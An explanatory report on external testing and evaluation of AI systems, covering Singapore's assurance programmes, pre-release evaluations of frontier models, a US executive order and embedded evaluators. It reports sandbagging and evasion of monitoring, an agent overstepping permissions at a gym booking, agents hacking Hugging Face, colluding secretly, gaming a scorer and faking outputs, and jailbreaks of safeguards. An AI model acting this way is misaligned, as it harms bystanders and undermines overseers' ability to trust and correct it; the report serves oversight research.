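| A | The application's facts with the experts' facts | A misread report |
| B | The application's recommendation with the experts' | Wrong advice, whatever the cause |
| C | The application's facts with each other | Contradictions, such as no growths found but a size given for the largest |
| D | The application's recommendation with the one the coded guidelines give for its own facts | Guidelines wrongly applied |
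| E | The experts' answers with each other and the guidelines | Mistakes in the answer key |

Most of the value came from testing the facts and the recommendation separately. Sometimes the application got a fact wrong but still gave the right recommendation, because several findings can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendation would have missed these errors, which might have harmed a later patient. The application extracted all eight facts at once, but the case study suggests that extracting them one at a time is significantly more accurate, which the hospital could use to improve the design.

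The exercise took around 30 hours and had some weaknesses. SoftServe did not run test E, so nobody systematically checked the answer key. The coded guidelines missed some unusual cases. The hospital had also changed its instructions to the model to get the facts in a machine-readable format, so SoftServe tested a slightly different version from the one that produced the usual summaries.

A hundred reports were also too few to predict accuracy in real use, for which the case study suggests 1,000 examples. If the application had got 95 of the 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 89% to 98%, a wide range for cancer screening. The actual scores are confidential to the hospital and SoftServe.

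The case study calls an expert in the loop "imperative" both while building such a system and afterwards, which was not the answer the hospital had hoped for. The study suggests a compromise in which the application rates its confidence in each fact and sends doubtful cases to a person.

### A permanent sandbox

On 7 July 2025 the Foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026, according to GovInsider, the pilot and sandbox together had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, including AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

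Deployers make the main choices in the sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation introduces them to testers, and each deployer picks a partner after commercial discussions. The pair then has three months to complete the tests and write a case study. According to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the organisers charge nothing for introductions or guidance, but the tester may charge a fee. In 2025 the organisers were working on a subsidy to help deployers pay part of that fee. Some testers may work for free in the hope of winning a customer, which gives them at least as much reason to be lenient as a fee would.

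Sector regulators can observe unless the participant objects. Nobody certifies the application. The published case study covers the risks, test design, metrics, difficulties and effort involved, but not the results. An application that failed badly could therefore get much the same case study as one that did well, so customers learn only that a test took place. These terms are a reasonable way to persuade nervous companies to try outside testing, and other testers can learn from the methods.

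### The starter kits and a proposed international standard

The pilot also informed IMDA's testing manual, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). IMDA consulted on a draft in 2025 and published version 1.0 in January 2026. The kit is voluntary, and IMDA describes it as a technical expansion of the testing section in the 2024 framework. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and prompts written to defeat the application's safeguards.

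A tester using the kit first identifies which of these risks apply and sets a threshold for each. Testing starts with the application's final output, as a user would see it. If that output is poor, the tester examines components such as the input filter or the system that looks up documents. Finally, the tester compares the results with the thresholds, and the organisation decides what to fix. The hospital case shows why testing components may be worthwhile even when the output looks fine.

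IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service, so each organisation sets its own baseline. That makes sense, but readers can learn little from a claim that an application "met the baseline" unless the organisation also publishes the baseline.

The kit also begins to address the English and Western slant of the 2023 catalogue. It lists benchmarks on Singapore's law, general facts and undesirable content, though IMDA was still developing all of them in January. It recommends no standard benchmark for bias or data leakage, since both depend too much on the application.

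A second kit, for AI agents, followed on 14 October 2026. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was told to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had booked the class could miss this. Testers using the new kit therefore examine the tools an agent used, the information it opened and whether it kept to its permissions.

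Singapore has also promoted its testing methods internationally. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI systems. IMDA and EnterpriseSG, the government's enterprise agency, say in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) that the standard would make test results easier to reproduce and compare. The proposal went to an international committee meeting in Singapore that month, where more than 35 national bodies were expected.

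Participants in the pilot had asked for a standard like this so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result, which they can't count on today. BSA had called the field too immature for such standards, and IMDA still describes the science of AI testing as evolving. A standard for designing and recording tests could probably stay useful as the science changes, but one that required particular datasets would quickly become outdated.

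### How a testing firm gets accredited

On 14 October 2026, the Foundation launched its AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP), introducing the accreditation that the framework had promised "eventually". The programme is open to companies that sell the testing of generative AI applications as a service, but not to those that sell only testing software.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a firm names the specific testing services it wants recognised, and the Foundation checks its competence in them against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. A separate assessment covers the company's track record, finances and capacity to do the work, and whether its declared business matches what it can do. The firm must also show a commitment to business activity in Singapore. This requirement is unrelated to testing skill, which suggests that AI TAP is partly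 industrial policy.

The programme charges no application or accreditation fees, which keeps it open to small firms. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply for renewal. A short term makes sense because a firm that was good at testing chatbots in 2025 may know little about testing agents.

Resaro, Vulcan, PwC Singapore, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering won accreditation at the launch, Chee reported. All five names appear among the pilot's testers, though PwC is listed there without "Singapore", and together they tested nine of the 17 applications. The Foundation has therefore accredited experienced firms that it already knew. It will need to show that firms it does not know can also win accreditation. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, has encouraged more firms to apply.

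Ng also stressed that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every kind of AI system (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). The Foundation recognises each firm for particular competencies, so buyers need to check that a firm's accreditation covers the testing they want.

The Foundation warns buyers that accreditation does not guarantee that an application is safe. A test covers an agreed set of risks at the time of testing, not later changes to the application. New risks, differences in how an organisation deploys the application, and problems that arise when it connects to other companies' systems may need separate attention. The Foundation adds that the buyer remains responsible for any remaining risk.

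These disclaimers are honest, but the one about later changes excludes a great deal. If the hospital moved its summariser to a newer Claude model, SoftServe's results would no longer apply to the system in use. A firm's accreditation may have ten months left when its report on a chatbot is already out of date. Anyone relying on such a report should ask for the date and the version tested.

### The missing test of independence

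The 2024 framework said that accreditation could confirm testers' independence as well as their competence. AI TAP's published criteria cover only competence and the state of the business. They don't restrict a testing firm's ownership, its other work for a client, or fees that depend on the result. According to the AI Verify Foundation's launch notice, the first firms met requirements for technical competency, operational readiness, financial sustainability and good standing.

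The financial check may help a little, because a firm with healthy accounts can better afford to lose a client who dislikes its findings. But the accounts could be healthy because one client provides most of the firm's income. The published accreditation criteria omit even the pilot's requirement that the tester be a different organisation from the builder and deployer. Some firms, especially accountants, may have strict conflict-of-interest rules of their own, but a buyer can't infer that from the accreditation.

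This is a serious gap, since impartiality is part of what an accreditor recognises under the ISO/IEC definition. The Foundation could close it fairly easily by adopting the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on ownership, other business and payment.

### Frontier models and the AI Safety Institute

The pilot and sandbox deliberately excluded tests of underlying models on their own, and AI TAP is also for firms that test applications. This is usually the right priority for a hospital or bank, but a dangerous capability in a frontier model could go undetected even after many application tests. SoftServe's work on polyp reports could not have shown whether Claude would help someone plan a cyberattack, and an accredited firm hired to test a helpline has no reason to check.

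Singapore's AI Safety Institute is responsible for testing models and works largely with other governments. In November 2024 it co-led a trial test of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers build applications on, with the American and British institutes. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls this a "proof-of-concept" for international testing.

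Joint tests with Japan, published in February 2025, examined whether models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* reports that the tests covered ten languages and five categories of harm. This is a useful speciality for Singapore because developers who test mainly in English could easily miss failures in other languages. Both exercises were meant mainly to develop methods that several governments could share, and developers did not have to pass either one before releasing a model.

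## Testing before release under voluntary agreements

Outsiders usually get to test a frontier model before release because its developer has agreed to let them, not because a law requires it. The developer gives them access to a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development. The testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, run their tests while the model stays on the developer's servers, and often show the developer their report before publishing it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes most of this arrangement, which the company has used with various outside groups since it launched GPT-4 in 2023.

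### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. These dates come from miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and miclchen researched them with the AI model Claude and spot-checked them. OpenAI also reports a three-week evaluation in its GPT-5 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, outside assessors of GPT-5 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

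METR checked GPT-5 for three dangers. The model might make AI researchers more than ten times as productive, which could speed up AI development faster than anyone could manage. It might mislead its developers about its abilities or sabotage their work. It might also be capable of what METR calls rogue replication, which means acquiring its own computing resources and keeping itself running outside human control.

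No test measures the three dangers directly, so METR reasoned from its usual estimate, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a plausible range of 65 minutes to four and a half hours. The figure for OpenAI's earlier model o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes. METR judged that a model at GPT-5's level was far from posing any of them.

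That argument fails if the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). METR therefore ran an automated monitor over the reasoning traces from 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. However, people who read some of the traces found GPT-5 reasoning that it was being tested, and once it correctly named the METR task it was working on.

METR also asked OpenAI for background information that no outsider could get by testing. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. These answers affect how the test results should be interpreted. For instance, if OpenAI had penalised the model in training for writing down suspicious thoughts, a clean reasoning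 trace would be very weak evidence of alignment. METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results weren't misleading.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose any of the three dangers. It thought this conclusion would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

### What METR could not rule out

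METR acknowledged not using rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests. It considered this very unlikely for GPT-5, because faking the results without detection seemed well beyond models at the time. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. Reading reasoning traces would therefore give an evaluator less reassurance about Astra than it gave METR about GPT-5.

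METR also had to trust the background information OpenAI provided. In November 2025, it used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model, and said it had not independently verified OpenAI's answers and was assuming they were true.

The most serious limitation was timing. All three dangers could arise before a public release, while a company is using a model internally or if someone steals the weights. The Future of Life Institute reports that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI had deployed it broadly inside the company. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed.

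METR's partial solution was to forecast. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extended the trend in time horizons six months ahead and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it still considered too low for catastrophic risk. The forecast seems to have held up. Even before METR excluded reward hacking, its estimate for GPT-5.4, released within that period, was only about 13 hours. But METR acknowledges that a forecast from past trends can't anticipate a sudden breakthrough. Evaluators with continuing access inside the company would have a better chance of noticing one.

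### Who approves the report

OpenAI reviews and approves its outside assessors' publications, and lists METR's GPT-5 report among those it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would look only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

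OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Every pre-release report should include a similarly frank note.

OpenAI has also published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. The excerpts define confidential information to include the outputs of any model version that the public can't use, and the assessor's own findings from such a version. Assessors work largely on checkpoints, some of which never become public. If an assessor finds a fault in an early checkpoint and OpenAI fixes it before launch, the assessor would still need OpenAI's written approval to publish the finding after launch. Under one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

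OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts access and tokens, which it also uses for its other research. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs developers' goodwill to test the next model early.

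### How much time evaluators get

miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. These are some of them:

| Model | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" by METR's account |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
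| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The rows in the table aren't all comparable, so together they don't establish a rise followed by a fall. METR and SecureBio run different tests, and SecureBio's eight days don't show how long anyone else had with GPT-5.5. The fairest comparison is between METR's evaluations of OpenAI models, where the time roughly tripled between 2024 and GPT-5 and then fell by a week. None of the evaluations in the table lasted 20 business days. Assessing a substantially novel system often takes at least that long, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which miclchen quotes.

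Companies have told the Future of Life Institute that they gave evaluators longer access. Google DeepMind reported giving at least one evaluator between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported giving an evaluator more than five weeks with Grok 4. Neither company names its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them what testing they did.

The number of days can also overstate how much testing was possible. METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

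Apollo Research received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. That was probably the right decision, since a rushed finding of no problems would have been worse than no assessment.

SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity group, was able to evaluate two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days, from 2 to 9 April, because it had its tests ready. It ran four sets of biology questions and two sets of tasks for AI agents, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours talking with the model. On a test of practical virology, GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than any of the human specialists who had taken it. SecureBio also found that some of the model's refusals still contained part of the answer.

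SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and said it was uncertain whether one could. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) appeared on 23 April, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended.

Figures for later models are scarce. miclchen's list ends with GPT-5.5, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) summarises that summer's tests but gives no access dates. Neither source can show whether evaluators got more time with the models of autumn 2026.

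The Sol report shows that the version of the model may matter as much as the number of days. OpenAI had switched off its biology content filter for the GPT-5.5 tests, but the model still refused many of the agent tasks, so SecureBio could conclude little from those tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a helpful-only version. One task was to get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The normal version refused outright, but the helpful-only version did better than every other model SecureBio had tested. However, the method it found would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

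### What the industry wants outside tests for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), based on its member companies' practices, sets out three purposes for outside tests: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Each purpose calls for different access.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun selected tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine the argument from the results to a claim of safety. These reviewers mainly need documents. They can notice that a "bioweapons" test measures textbook microbiology, but reading about a method won't reveal a mistake in how someone ran it.

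OpenAI used this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user trained it further. Few outsiders have the equipment for such a large training experiment, so OpenAI ran it itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others.

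Robustness means testing the developer's claims with different methods, as METR and Apollo do. It also covers attacks on the safeguards, for which the Forum suggests giving testers a version of the model with realistic safeguards, along with a list of known weaknesses so that they don't waste time rediscovering them. Outsiders' methods vary in quality, and the Forum warns that few experts combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at getting a model to perform at its best.

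In supplementation, outside experts help with the developer's internal testing. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked biologists to work through their own scenarios with a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice. This work is valuable, but the experts were answering a question OpenAI had set, for its own assessment. Under the strict ISO/IEC definition, much supplementation would probably count as first-party assessment, and a developer that lists it under "external testing" overstates how independently its models were checked.

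The Forum leaves the timing to developers, who may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. This protects trade secrets, but it requires the developer to know in advance what an assessor will need. With METR's checklist, by contrast, the evaluator decided what to ask.

### OpenAI's advice on reports

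In its May 2026 recommendations, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports, because each kind of claim needs a different set-up. To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the best tools a capable user would have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack a realistic opponent could carry out.

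OpenAI also wants evaluators to report how they checked for five things that distort scores: reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published six months earlier, shows why this is useful. Its main estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting the model's cheating as success raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Doing both gave about 5 hours 15 minutes. Because the report includes all four estimates, readers can see that METR's conclusion would hold under any of them.

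Another good suggestion is to report the expected cost of each successful attack, because a low success rate can sound reassuring even when a success is affordable. If an attack works 2% of the time and each try costs $10, a success costs about $500 on average.

OpenAI has asked evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. That is a reasonable minimum, since many customers will use Codex, but an evaluator who used only Codex could badly underestimate a model. When METR tried Codex's set-up on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, far below the result from METR's own set-up, though the comparison wasn't exact.

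The recommendations focus on what the evaluator should disclose. OpenAI's list of details for a report omits how much time the evaluator had, what it asked for but didn't get, and whether the developer approved the text. These would be easy to add, and METR has already published most of them voluntarily.

### Government institutes as evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also depend on developers' consent to test models before release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. CAISI's agreements with major developers focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The US testing began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump.

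The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the agency access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require public transparency about the testing or cover all frontier companies.

Both institutes tested GPT-5's ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and both tested its safeguards. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the deepest access listed for any outside evaluator of GPT-5 was to a helpful-only model. This suggests that the government institutes did not get deeper access than private evaluators and that neither examined the weights.

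Governments have two other advantages. One is classified knowledge. Developers and private evaluators may not know which weaknesses in a power grid are exploitable, or which step in making a weapon holds attackers back. The Frontier Model Forum recognises that outsiders can be particularly helpful in classified areas for this reason.

The other is access to models that companies are keeping from the public. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, it shared the model only with American organisations, except for the UK institute, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Within the US government, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos, but the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity reportedly didn't have it.

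Government institutes can also run out of time. The UK institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI had one week. With GPT-5.5, the UK institute took six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak", a single attack method that got past the cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the UK institute could not verify the final configuration before the model was released.

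### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by attributing America's lead in AI partly to the country's refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

The order directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks of a model's hacking ability. A model that does well enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the administration had considered 90 days. Thirty days would be longer than any period in miclchen's table and would just about meet the AI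 Evaluator Forum's 20 business days.

The director of the NSA, in consultation with others, decides which models the government may include, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The order therefore gives an intelligence agency the deciding role, though the Commerce Department already had a testing programme. This probably brings in more expertise on cyberattacks, but it also makes published results less likely. Because the benchmarks measure only hacking, a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

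The Congressional Research Service identifies several other gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short. The order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear which organisations should do the technical work. A government store of sensitive details about frontier models would also be an attractive target for spies.

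Agencies had until 1 August to write the framework. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) that an official said it was final. But on 3 August, Constantin wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

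Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. The case for keeping the rest secret is much weaker. Which companies have agreed to take part, how long the government gets to test a model, and what happens when it finds a problem could all be published without revealing the test questions. Without that information, nobody outside can tell whether the framework is working or even whether anyone has used it.

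Mondaq suggests that participation in voluntary testing could be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and invite scrutiny on national security grounds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Developers deciding whether to volunteer their next model are surely aware that the government can also compel them to act.

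### Can a developer shape the result?

The main objection to voluntary testing is that the developer controls too much of it. The developer chooses the evaluator, the version, the dates and the background information, and may have a veto over the report. It can get a favourable result without cheating, because an evaluator who gets a model late, or without the helpful-only version, will find less.

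Some companies keep even more control. Google DeepMind lets its outside testers choose their own methods, but according to the Future of Life Institute, its own staff rate the severity of the testers' findings and write the reports. A company can also skip outside testing altogether. The institute compared eight developers in late 2025 and found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

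Shakeel Hashim of Transformer cites the GPT-5.5 case as proof that the system is broken. The UK institute found a serious flaw but couldn't confirm the fix, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait. Hashim accepts that the model may be perfectly safe, but objects that the public has only OpenAI's word for it and argues that no developer should decide alone whether a model is safe to release.

Defenders of voluntary access can point to results it has produced without legislation. In six hours of work, the UK institute found a flaw that OpenAI could fix before launch. FAR.AI, another outside group, spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 and found a technique that got past some of its protections, along with other weak points that OpenAI said it was working on. Apollo found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of tests designed to provoke deception, compared with 8% for o3. METR called its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max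 "an excellent step forward" and saw an advantage in trying out methods before a formal oversight relationship added friction.

Voluntary testing finds real faults, but critics are right that a clean result may reflect the conditions the developer set as much as the model. The list of successes is also selective, since it contains only findings that developers published or allowed evaluators to publish.

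Developers could answer much of the objection without waiting for a law. They could guarantee a minimum testing period that restarts if the checkpoint changes, and let whoever finds a serious flaw retest the repair before launch. For GPT-5.5, a retest might have meant a short delay while the UK institute repeated its attack. Developers could also put METR's informal understanding into the contract, so that a review could remove secrets but not conclusions. But these terms would be voluntary, and the companies that most need outside testing may be the least likely to agree to them.

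## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

A test just before release can't show what a model did during development. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal model unavailable to the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem began much earlier in development. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access inside the company. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced such programmes, on quite different terms.

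### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigation, The Decoder reported. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate this one. METR acted under that agreement rather than any legal power, and the agreement limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 7 to 13 July.

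The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of METR's report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned on two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. METR took no payment, though OpenAI covered the investigators' use of AI models for analysis, worth roughly $400,000 at list prices.

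OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

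An outsider could not have established that motive without the reasoning traces. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but its own records would not have shown why. The finding also matters for prevention, because a company that thought its agents were seeking only an answer key might protect the answers but not the scorer.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the company's plans for repair. It also excluded similar message boards that agents had been using since May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators could read what the internal model had done, but they couldn't run experiments on it because OpenAI had shut it down. They therefore couldn't test how it would have behaved under other conditions, such as an easier task.

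The transcripts were also imperfect evidence. In more than 7% of them, agents had faked the output of a command, though the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot. The investigators found no successful tampering with the master records in their sample. Because they had so much text to read in so little time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. At least once, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious, and a follow-up review by another AI analyst was also too lenient.

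OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR said the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. The restrictions on scope probably limited what the public learned more than the redactions did. OpenAI published its own account of the incident, which METR did not see beforehand and had no mandate to check.

### Anthropic gives METR a desk

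In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

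Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to keep its promise by bringing in a team of six from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment and a workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what they publish. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

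Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly comfortably. It refuses fees, and in August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. Operational independence is harder for any embedded evaluator because it needs the host's computers, data and permission.

### What METR found at Anthropic

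METR published its first results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR assessed how much AI had sped up Anthropic's AI development, one of the dangers it had checked for in GPT-5.

The work began on 12 August, two months before the announcement, and lasted eleven weeks. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

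METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Progress on that index was 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

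An outsider might have estimated the trend from public scores, with less data, but only the private documents showed that Anthropic was less sure than it had said publicly about how much AI had sped up its research. In August, the company had reported publicly that the speedup was large but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

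Anthropic's public statement was arguably accurate, but it sounded more definite than the company's own analysis supported. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is the best evidence so far that embedding evaluators works, because METR read a document that no outsider would otherwise have seen, disagreed with Anthropic about a safety threshold, and published the disagreement.

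However, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate worry, particularly in a report about how to develop AI faster, but the redactions also prevent critics from checking whether METR weighed the evidence sensibly.

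METR had the right to describe the effect of the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. The public still has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but a second evaluator with the same access would be more convincing.

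### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It assigned each organisation a particular subject instead of giving one team broad access.

Apollo will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a separate assessment of the company's monitoring. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

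Goodfire, which studies the activity inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also mentions a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it hardly counts as third-party evaluation in the ISO/IEC sense.

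Apollo and Transluce have published fairly detailed terms, which differ from METR's at Anthropic.

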